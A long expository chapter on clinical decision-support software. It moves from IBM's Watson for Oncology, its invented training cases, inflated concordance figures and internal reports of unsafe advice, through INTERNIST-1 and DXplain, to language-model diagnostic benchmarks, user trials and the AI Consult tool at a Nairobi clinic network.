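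Watson for Oncology was trained on few cases, and most of what is known about them comes from STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). As of July 2017, the number of cases for each of eight cancers ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors had trained the program for each type. The cases were "synthetic", meaning that Sloan Kettering's doctors and IBM's engineers had made up the patients. Just ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 1,024 combinations, so even 635 cases could not cover them all, although people who invent cases can include rare ones on purpose.

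Invented patients have no recorded recovery, relapse or death, so the program could learn only which treatment a Sloan Kettering doctor would have chosen. Real records contain outcomes, but they are hard to learn from because doctors give the harshest treatments to patients strong enough to bear them, and those patients might have lived longer anyway.

Sloan Kettering used real cases at first, then switched to invented ones. In a statement quoted in Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), the hospital said that old cases do not necessarily reflect the newest standards of care, and that invented ones could include a wider range of treatments. Invented cases are a reasonable way to teach current practice, but they cannot show which current practice works best. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, openly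 said that the program contained the hospital's preferences, which he called "a very unapologetic bias". He thought the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials.

Watson also needed retraining as medicine changed. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that one conference presentation changed the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer within a week. Watson could not keep up, because people had to add the new literature and cases. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer. Unlike the *Jeopardy!* system, Watson for Oncology depended on specialists to supply its knowledge, so IBM had the same maintenance problem as Digital had with XCON.

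### The 93% figure from India

Most published research on the product measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation agreed with that of a group of doctors. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), took place at Manipal Hospital in Bangalore. It compared recommendations that Watson made in 2016 for 638 breast cancers with the treatment plans that the hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists, had made between 2014 and 2016, and reported 93% concordance. Three of the eleven authors worked for IBM and a fourth had retired from it. Another author was Edward Shortliffe, the main developer of MYCIN.

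Two features of the study design raised the agreement figure. The study counted a case as agreement if the board's treatment appeared anywhere among Watson's green or orange options. If it appeared in neither group, the board reviewed the case again, without seeing Watson's answer, in case newer drugs or guidelines had changed its choice. Coiera points out that agreement before the second review was only 73%, and that the board's choice matched a green option in 46% of cases.

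In the second review, the board reconsidered about 172 cases and switched to one of Watson's options in roughly 127 of them. Coiera objects that the board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the agreement rate could not fall. If the board had also reviewed the other 466 cases and moved away from Watson's options in a tenth of them, the final figure would have been about 86% instead of 93%. He therefore prefers the original 73%. But that figure is unfair to Watson, because it compares plans from as early as 2014 with advice from 2016. The agreement rate between doctors and a program working from the same knowledge is probably between 73% and 93%. IBM disclosed both steps in a 2016 post, when the figure after the second review was 90%.

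Coiera also criticized the study for not reporting the usual number of orange options, since a list of ten would match a doctor's choice far more easily than a list of two, and for leaving out several rare types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on. Coiera further noted that two trained oncologists read every patient's records and entered the relevant facts by hand, so the study did not test Watson on reading records, the task that had caused so much trouble in Houston.

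### Why agreement varied so much

Results elsewhere were far more mixed. A systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, covers 26 studies of Watson for Oncology with concordance between 23.2% and 95.83%. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an even wider range across cancer types at a single Chinese cancer centre. For *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice*, they entered the records of 362 patients into the system and found concordance of 96% for ovarian cancer, slightly above 80% for lung and breast cancer, 74% for rectal cancer, 64% for colon and cervical cancer, and only 12% for stomach cancer.

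Of the eight cancer types in IBM's documents, ovarian cancer had the fewest training cases and lung cancer had the most, so the number of cases can't explain these differences. In 88% of stomach cancer cases, the doctors had chosen a treatment that was not on Watson's list.

Much of the disagreement between Watson and East Asian doctors about stomach cancer comes from S-1, an oral chemotherapy commonly used in Japan, South Korea and China. American guidelines still classed it as experimental in 2018, so Sloan Kettering did not use it. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports 54.5% concordance among 235 patients in Qingdao, China. Of these patients, 55 had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Watson did not offer. If it had, concordance would have been 77.9%.

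Park and Chae found much higher concordance, 87%, among 322 patients in Daegu, South Korea. But half of their patients had stage I cancer, and nearly all of those needed only watching and waiting after surgery. In stage IV, where the cancer has spread to distant organs, concordance was 46%, and all 26 disagreements concerned S-1 with cisplatin. With the same mix of stages as the Qingdao hospital, the Korean hospital's overall rate would have been about 76%. Differences in patients and one missing drug combination can account for most of the gap between the two studies, without any difference in the program's quality.

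Even American specialists did not always agree with Watson. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* describes three breast cancer experts who made a total of 223 treatment choices. They picked a green option 78.5% of the time and a red one 12% of the time. The expert who had once worked at Sloan Kettering chose green options 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. The difference is consistent with the program having learned that hospital's habits, but it could easily be due to chance.

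*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies covering 2,463 patients and reported overall concordance of 81.5% among the 1,807 patients with suitable data. The paper's figures for each stage combine to give 84%, so the overall figure may be slightly wrong. Counting only green options lowers the rate to 52.7%.

| Study | Cases | Green or orange | Green only |
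|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, first comparison | 638 breast cancers, India | 73% | 46% |
| Somashekhar and colleagues, after second review | the same 638 | 93% | – |
| American breast cancer experts | 223 choices | 88% | 78.5% |
| Tian and colleagues | 235 stomach cancers, China | 54.5% | 43% |
| Park and Chae | 322 stomach cancers, South Korea | 87% | 73% |
| Zhou, Zeng and Li | 1,807 (green or orange) and 2,463 (green only), several cancers | 81.5% | 52.7% |

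Some of the studies made the concordance rate look better by leaving out patients whom Watson could not handle. Zhou, Zeng and Li describe a Chinese study of lung cancer that began with 182 patients and dropped 33 because the program did not support their cases. Concordance among the remaining 149 was 65.8%, or about 98 patients, who made up 54% of the original group. Declining the unsupported cases was still safer than giving unsuitable advice. Adding two Chinese drugs to Watson's options would have raised concordance among the 149 from 65.8% to 93.2%.

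Cost and insurance also mattered. Researchers in South Korea reported in 2017 that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. In China many patients could not afford trastuzumab, a drug for one type of breast cancer, and had to start with chemotherapy. A hospital in Denmark agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre there, thought the program relied too much on American studies and too little on large international ones.

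IBM let hospitals add local treatments to Watson, but doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand saw little point in adding their own guidelines only to get the same guidelines back.

Other disagreements arose from individual patients' conditions, so a list of local drugs would not have prevented them. In the Chinese lung cancer study, one patient with stage III cancer also had active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard combination of chemotherapy and radiation, which could have spread the tuberculosis rapidly and killed the patient. The doctors treated the tuberculosis first. Watson had failed to account for the more urgent danger, as MYCIN did with cholera. In another study, Watson ruled out a suitable combination of drugs because of one poor kidney test. The doctors repeated the test a week later and gave the drugs because the result had improved.

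### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a tumour board chooses the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients, and that somebody later finds out which 80. Two programs, P and Q, each give a single recommendation per patient and agree with the board in 80 cases:

| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the board, both right | 80 | 60 |
| Agrees with the board, both wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Disagrees, program right | 20 | 0 |
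| Disagrees, board right | 0 | 20 |
| Concordance | 80% | 80% |
| Program's accuracy | 100% | 60% |

A program can change a patient's treatment only when it disagrees with the board, because when they agree, the patient gets the treatment the doctors had already planned. Programs P and Q have the same concordance rate, even though a board that always followed P would choose better treatments for 20 patients and one that always followed Q would choose worse treatments for 20.

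A program's accuracy can't differ from the board's by more than their rate of disagreement, which is 20 percentage points here. If 93% of single recommendations matched, the program could be at most seven points better or worse than the doctors. This limit doesn't apply to the Indian study's 93%, because that figure counts matches with a whole list of options. The first comparison found 54% disagreement when only the green options were counted. That allows a gap of up to 54 points, so the limit is of little use there.

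IBM accepted part of this argument. According to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, the company thought a program that always agreed with doctors would add little value. But then a hospital with good specialists could benefit only from the disagreements, and a high concordance rate does not show that Watson was right in those cases. In one study, ten Chinese oncologists agreed with Watson about half the time on high-risk breast cancer. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers cautioned that disagreement does not imply that one treatment is correct and the other is not.

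High concordance is more useful where there are no specialists. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital that employed no oncologists, general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Advice close to a tumour board's could have greatly improved their patients' care. But these doctors were the least likely to notice a bad recommendation, and the concordance studies had tested the program on other hospitals' patients.

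A later study at Manipal Hospital came closer to measuring Watson's effect. In *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues showed the tumour board Watson's advice after the board had made each decision. The board changed its plan in 136 cases. It gave newer evidence as the reason in 55% of these, a better personalized alternative in 30%, and new insights from patient data and clinical experience in the rest.

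This is better evidence than concordance, because experienced doctors considered the advice and found some of it persuasive. The researchers called the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but they did not follow the patients to see whether the new plans worked better. The 136 changes may therefore have helped more patients than they harmed, or the reverse.

Tian and colleagues measured survival, unlike Somashekhar and colleagues, the 2019 Chinese study and the meta-analysis. The patients in Qingdao whose treatment matched one of Watson's options lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Concordance was still associated with longer survival after adjustment for cancer stage and two other factors.

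Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice had nearly twice the survival of the others, but their doctors weren't following Watson, because the researchers entered the records only after treatment. About half of the patients whose treatment didn't match had received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective. If they are right, the choice of drugs can't explain much of the gap for those patients. Advanced cancer was also more common among patients whose treatment didn't match, and doctors may have departed from standard treatment because a patient was frail or had already done badly. A randomized trial, in which chance decides whose doctors see the program's advice, would deal with this problem, but IBM had not run one when it began selling the product.

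### The internal documents

In June and July 2017 Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health and a co-author of the Indian breast cancer study, gave two presentations about the product to colleagues. STAT obtained parts of his slides and reported on them in 2018. IBM's specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Some of the advice conflicted with national guidelines.

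In one example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns against using it in patients with serious bleeding because it can cause fatal haemorrhage. The case was apparently hypothetical. Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from IBM's testing of the system and had not gone to a real patient. STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the documents, and *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) went further and reported that no patients had been harmed.

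The hospital pointed out that the purpose of testing is to find such errors, and that the tool was meant to supplement a doctor's judgement. A competent oncologist would probably have caught this mistake. But it was elementary, since a single if-then rule like MYCIN's could have blocked the drug for any patient with serious bleeding, and IBM was already selling the program to hospitals when Norden gave his presentations. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to feedback, with 11 software releases in the past year that included national guidelines for several cancers.

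Norden largely blamed the training, criticizing the small number of cases, which IBM had chosen "without statistical input", and the reliance on a few specialists' views. He proposed adding more cases, or starting from standard guidelines and marking Sloan Kettering's own preferences separately. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida, which had helped promote the product, told IBM that the hospital had bought it for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

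The slides were equally critical of the research. According to one, IBM's concordance studies had a design that "makes negative findings unlikely". Customers would want evidence that the program improved care or saved money, and Norden thought it was unlikely to do either in its current form. He warned that a rigorous study might be "embarrassing at best" and could seriously damage the business.

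Norden publicly defended selling the product without a clinical trial. He told STAT that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers either, because their value was obvious. The comparison is weak because a parachute's effect is large enough to see without a trial. A program that usually agrees with the doctor can have only a small effect on most patients, and trials are designed to detect small effects.

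### What IBM promised

IBM's marketing described a more powerful product than the one hospitals received. A sales representative claimed that Watson for Oncology could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, but it could only rank treatments based on its training by Sloan Kettering's doctors. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, denied that relying on one hospital biased the product, saying that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias. IBM later said that she had been talking about Watson in general. In 2018 John Kelly, the senior vice president in charge of Watson, said that it had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's historical patients and results, but according to the internal documents, the training cases were invented.

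Some customers misunderstood what they had bought. A surgeon at Jupiter told patients that using Watson was like a "worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group believed that Watson's database held information on how doctors around the world treated colon cancer and what had worked best. In fact, Watson's advice came from one or two doctors in New York. People who believed it drew on worldwide experience would have had reason to give it more weight than the advice of a specialist they knew.

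The program had some practical benefits. One Chinese study found that getting Watson's report took 7.3 minutes on average, compared with 15.5 minutes for a consultation with a panel of doctors. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Indian studies, said that for every case the tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for. At a hospital in South Korea, junior doctors used the evidence on Watson's screen to challenge their seniors. Amit Rauthan, an oncologist in Bangalore who had used the program for about two dozen patients, told STAT in an interview published by PBS that Watson mostly confirmed decisions he had already made.

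These are the benefits of a good reference tool. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson for Oncology, sometimes plus consulting costs. At Jupiter, a nurse also spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. More users might have been satisfied if IBM had made more modest claims about the product.

### Genomics and trial matching

Two related products did better on narrower tasks. Watson for Genomics took a list of the mutations in a patient's tumour and searched for drugs and clinical trials that targeted them. Researchers at the University of North Carolina ran it on 1,018 patients whose results a panel of specialists had already reviewed. They reported in *The Oncologist* that in 323 patients, or about 32%, it found potentially treatable mutations that the panel had not identified. Many of the additional findings reflected recently opened clinical trials.

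A mutation counts as potentially treatable if a relevant drug or trial exists, so the result does not mean that 323 patients would have lived longer. It is still more informative than a concordance rate, because it concerns what the program added to the experts' work. The task also suited the software because the mutations came as structured data instead of years of doctors' notes, the literature was too large for anyone to follow, and a specialist could check each suggestion by looking up the gene and the trial.

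Watson for Clinical Trial Matching screened patients to see which trials they might join. In a test with Highlands Oncology Group, an American cancer practice, and the drug company Novartis, coordinators needed 110 minutes to check 90 patients against three breast cancer trials by hand. With Watson they needed 24 minutes, 78% less, according to IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*. Most of the time was saved because the program automatically excluded 94% of the patients.

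Staff could easily remove a patient whom Watson wrongly kept on the list, but they would miss one it wrongly excluded unless somebody checked the exclusions. The time saved does not measure how often that happened. But missing a trial is less dangerous than receiving a drug that worsens bleeding, because the patient still gets the care they would have received anyway. pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* describes the work as a feasibility study, supported by the two organizations that took part.

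### Withdrawal and sale

IBM had discontinued both Watson for Oncology and Watson for Genomics by 2021. The genomics product had produced better results, but good performance on a useful task was not enough to sustain a business.

IBM had invested in Watson Health on the assumption of a huge market, and in 2017 it expected healthcare to be worth $200 billion over the following years. The division employed 7,000 people that year. IBM had spent about $4 billion on acquisitions for it, including $2.6 billion for Truven, which gave IBM access to data on 100 million patients. Watson for Oncology would have needed enormous sales to justify spending on that scale. Even at the top fee of $1,000 per patient, IBM would have needed a million patients a year to take in $1 billion.

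In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics businesses to Francisco Partners, a private-equity firm. The companies did not disclose the price, which Bloomberg reported as more than $1 billion. The buyer got medical databases, imaging software and other products, many of which IBM had acquired from other companies, and renamed the business Merative. IBM had already stopped selling the cancer program, so the price mostly reflects the value of those products.

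## Computer diagnosis from INTERNIST-1 to language models

Researchers judged Watson for Oncology mainly by its agreement with doctors, because nobody knew which treatment was best for each patient. Diagnoses are easier to check, since a biopsy, autopsy or decisive test often shows what the patient had. Since the 1950s, developers of diagnostic programs have tested them on one series of hard cases, the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes. In each conference, an expert works from a patient's written history and test results to a diagnosis, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that he chose such cases because they had ample data and known diagnoses. The series allows a rough comparison between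 programs built forty years apart.

### How INTERNIST-1 scored diseases

During the 1970s, Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1 to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN dealt with two kinds of infection. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported that after 15 person-years of work the program held profiles of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results.

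Each profile gave two ratings to every finding. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, expressed how strongly the finding suggested the disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, expressed how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, for how badly it needed an explanation, whatever the disease. The builders set these numbers by judgement, because the medical literature seldom contained exact figures. The program turned them into points:

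| Rating | Finding present and explained (evoking strength) | Expected finding absent (frequency) | Finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

Suppose a patient has a history of alcoholism (evoking strength 2 for alcoholic hepatitis), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (2), jaundice (1), and clumps of protein called Mallory bodies in a liver biopsy (3). These findings add 10 + 10 + 4 + 20, or 44 points, to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Most people with the disease have a fever (frequency 4), but this patient doesn't, so the score drops by 15. If the patient also has a finding of medium importance that the disease doesn't explain, the score drops by another 10, to 19.

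INTERNIST-1 accepted a diagnosis based only on how far its score exceeded those of competing diseases. Because a patient can have more than one disease, the program first had to work out which diseases were competitors. It treated two as competitors if together they explained no more findings than one of them did alone. It accepted the top-scoring disease if its lead was at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that points to a single disease. If the lead was smaller, the program asked questions to separate the candidates. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside every finding that disease could explain and began again with the rest.

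### The tests of 1982 and 1994

Miller and colleagues tested the program on conferences from 1969, a year they had not used during development. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, were all in the knowledge base.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Doctors who treated the patients | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, out of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
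| Incorrect diagnoses | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found almost as many diseases as the hospital's own doctors and named slightly fewer diseases that the patients did not have. The choice of cases helped it, though. Miller and colleagues estimated that its knowledge base covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and they thought the missing diagnoses were no rarer or more complex. On unselected cases, the program would therefore have found only about 41–44% of the diagnoses. The doctors' rate would probably have changed little, so the gap would have grown from 7 percentage points to more than 20.

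Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use and described the kinds of reasoning it lacked. It put every finding into a single list regardless of when the finding appeared, so it could not reason about time. It also could not reason about anatomy. In one case it failed to tell whether a mass pressing on the stomach came from the pancreas or the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis. It often missed how severe a problem was, could not consider several problems together, and could not withdraw a diagnosis when contrary evidence arrived.

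INTERNIST-1's most common fault was attributing findings to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium and a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, but the program's profile of the condition listed it without separating causes from effects. The program therefore treated the low potassium as explained and never looked for its cause. It also counted closely related findings twice, a weakness that MYCIN's builders had met with overlapping rules.

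By 1994 doctors could buy programs of this kind. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994) compared QMR, which grew out of INTERNIST-1, with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases of real patients, and the programs got between 52% and 71% of the diagnoses right. On average they suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable. But each program also suggested about two per case that the experts had not thought of but found relevant. A doctor who could pick out those two and ignore the rest might have benefited. Kassirer gave the programs a C in an editorial in the same issue, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (1994).

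### DXplain against two language models

DXplain, which Mass General Brigham dates to 1984, outlived most expert systems, and its knowledge base now holds more than 2,680 diseases. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 hard cases. The cases had apparently never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Each system could list 25 possible diagnoses.

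| Right diagnosis | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| Anywhere on the list, without them | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| In the first five, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and DXplain's lead over GPT-4 in the top row was only three patients. The laboratory that develops DXplain ran the study, and the language models dated from March 2024. Even so, a program with hand-built disease profiles performed about as well as general-purpose models not designed for medicine.

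The language models needed far less human preparation than DXplain. They read the case as a doctor had written it. For DXplain, six physicians marked the findings in the text and two researchers translated them into the program's vocabulary. Few doctors would do that for every patient, just as few would have answered MYCIN's 50 or 60 questions. Feldman and colleagues reported early work in which a language model does the translation, which could remove one of the oldest obstacles to using expert systems.

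DXplain's mistakes were easier to trace. It ranked a torn aorta too low because the patient had been in pain for three weeks and the disease's profile penalized a long illness too heavily. A developer could correct that penalty. Feldman and colleagues listed the language models' weaknesses as answers that change from run to run, invented facts and missing explanations. The two kinds of program also differed in which patients they missed. Across all versions of the cases, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis for 7 of the 12 patients GPT-4 missed, and GPT-4 listed it for 4 of the 9 DXplain missed.

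### Reasoning models on the same cases

Language models improved quickly on the conference cases. In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 22% of 75 cases. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, did so in 52% of 143 cases. It included the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in 78.3%. To check whether the model might have memorized published cases, they compared its scores on cases that appeared before and after its training data ended. It scored only slightly lower on the later cases (73.5% against 79.8%), a difference that chance could explain.

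INTERNIST-1's 58% in 1982 and o1-preview's 52% measure different things. INTERNIST-1 was tested only on cases whose diseases were in its knowledge base, after people had translated the text into its vocabulary, and it could earn credit for several diagnoses per patient. o1-preview was given cases without this selection or translation. Patients in the 2020s have also had many tests that did not exist in 1969, which may make their cases easier to diagnose or leave only more unusual diseases for the conferences. Comparing a program with doctors on the same cases is more reliable than comparing results from different decades.

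Six of the 105 cases from 1994 provide such a comparison. Their owners never released them, so that they could still be used as a test. o1-preview had a median score of 97% on a scale that also gives marks for reasoning, compared with 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with their usual reference sources. Because there are only six cases, the 95% interval for o1-preview's estimated 20-point lead over the doctors is wide, from just below zero to 41.

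Brodeur and colleagues then moved from published puzzles to the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They asked o1 and two experienced physicians for likely diagnoses at three points in each case. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing where they came from, and usually could not guess. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

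| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model's diagnosis was right for nine more of them than the better physician's. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two patients. Watson had done well on tidy test questions but struggled with real records, whereas this model worked from notes that nobody had cleaned up. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). But an emergency record is usually much shorter than the years of cancer notes that Watson could not handle in Houston.

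The experiment also tested only the writing of a second opinion, not managing a patient or making decisions in real time, as Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. An emergency doctor often needs to know which patient to see first more than which exact disease a patient has. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians did.

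### When the program must ask

In a conference case, the important facts have already been gathered. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, removed this advantage by turning 304 of the journal's cases into interviews. Each participant started with two or three sentences about a patient. A second language model held the full file and released a fact only if the participant asked the right question or ordered the right test, and every test had a price.

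The best version of Microsoft's system reached 85.5% accuracy, while 21 doctors averaged 19.9%. The system has one language model play five roles, including a doctor who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, used on its own, identified an antibiotic as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. Microsoft's system asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

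The doctors' score of 19.9% is weak evidence of how hospitals perform. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, reference works and language models so that they could not look up the published cases. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In Miller and colleagues' test, which used cases from the same series, the doctors who had treated the patients found 65% of the diagnoses, with colleagues, books and the patient available. The machine's score is impressive even without the comparison. A larger weakness of Nori and colleagues' test as a guide to practice is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so it could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none.

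Later benchmarks scored the diagnostic process as well as the diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks that required them to ask certain questions, complete certain clinical steps and reach the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of the patients correctly but met every requirement in only 29.4% of tasks, the best result of any model. The averages across all models were 73.6% and 13.4%. The clinical steps were a bigger problem than the questions. Grok-4.7 covered 87.5% of the required questions but scored 35.1% on the required steps.

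A strict checklist overstates the danger if some of its steps were unnecessary, and a good doctor might fail it too. But a model that skips a test and guesses correctly will sometimes skip the same test and guess wrong, and a score based only on diagnoses would not show that it skipped the test. This gap between headline score and reliability resembles Watson's.

Models also remain weak at differential diagnosis, the weighing of rival explanations, which INTERNIST-1's builders considered central. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that could request one piece of information per turn. They averaged 66.6% on the diagnosis and 43.6% on reasoning about the alternatives, which was the weakest part for every model. Newer models tended to score higher on the test. A study of 21 models by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School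 and colleagues likewise found high accuracy on final diagnoses and poorer lists of alternatives, according to HealthDay (2026). These findings are compatible with o1-preview's good lists, because Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if a list included the right disease, and such a list can still omit others that a careful doctor would rule out.

### Scores with a person in the loop

In a trial at the University of Oxford, models that did well on their own were of little help to the public. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain for the study (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Each participant read a scenario, such as a student's sudden severe headache, and had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants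 to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use.

Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than these users. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

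In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. Roughly 26 percentage points were therefore lost because the model did not get, or did not use, the facts in the scenario, and at least another 34 because people left the right suggestion out of their final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Only 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, which also made it hard for people to pick out the right ones. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

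McCarthy thought MYCIN would be adequate if its user had common sense and knew the program's limits. The Oxford participants had common sense but could not tell which symptoms mattered. Simulated patients got better results than the human participants, so conversations with them did not predict these failures. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions, but only another trial with real users would show whether it helped them.

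Using the models also helped doctors less than the models' own scores suggested. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 for the six cases from the 1994 set. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors, many of whom had hardly used such a program before, may have written poorer prompts than the researchers.

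In some trials, doctors do benefit from a model's help. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a similar trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues give the median scores as 41% with GPT-4, 34% without it and 42% for GPT-4 alone, so doctors using the model scored nearly as well as the model did by itself. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* reports that Google's diagnostic system AMIE also helped generalists with the conference cases. The benefit seems to depend on the task and on how the program presents its advice.

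A doctor can also make the model worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on 61 conference cases, which they answered alone, after helpful remarks from an expert, and after misleading ones. The remarks could push the models toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. A doctor who mentions a wrong diagnosis may therefore get agreement instead of an independent second opinion. Watson for Oncology did not have this weakness, because it received the patient's details without the doctor's view.

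### The safety net in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried both rules and language models. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its electronic records as reminders for common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, with help from other improvement efforts. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the rules were too narrow for the variety of patients a clinician sees in a day.

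Penda's first language-model tool, in 2024, ran only when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes a section and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Only a red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but may overrule it. The team spent months adjusting details such as the timing and number of alerts. When alerts came too late, clinicians had already told patients the plan and were reluctant to take it back. When the tool flagged every gap in a patient's history, it produced too many red alerts. Penda used GPT-4o because a stronger but slower model would have responded after the clinician had made the decision.

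Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with it. That was about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that roughly a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. The share of visits that began with a red signal also fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned from the alerts.

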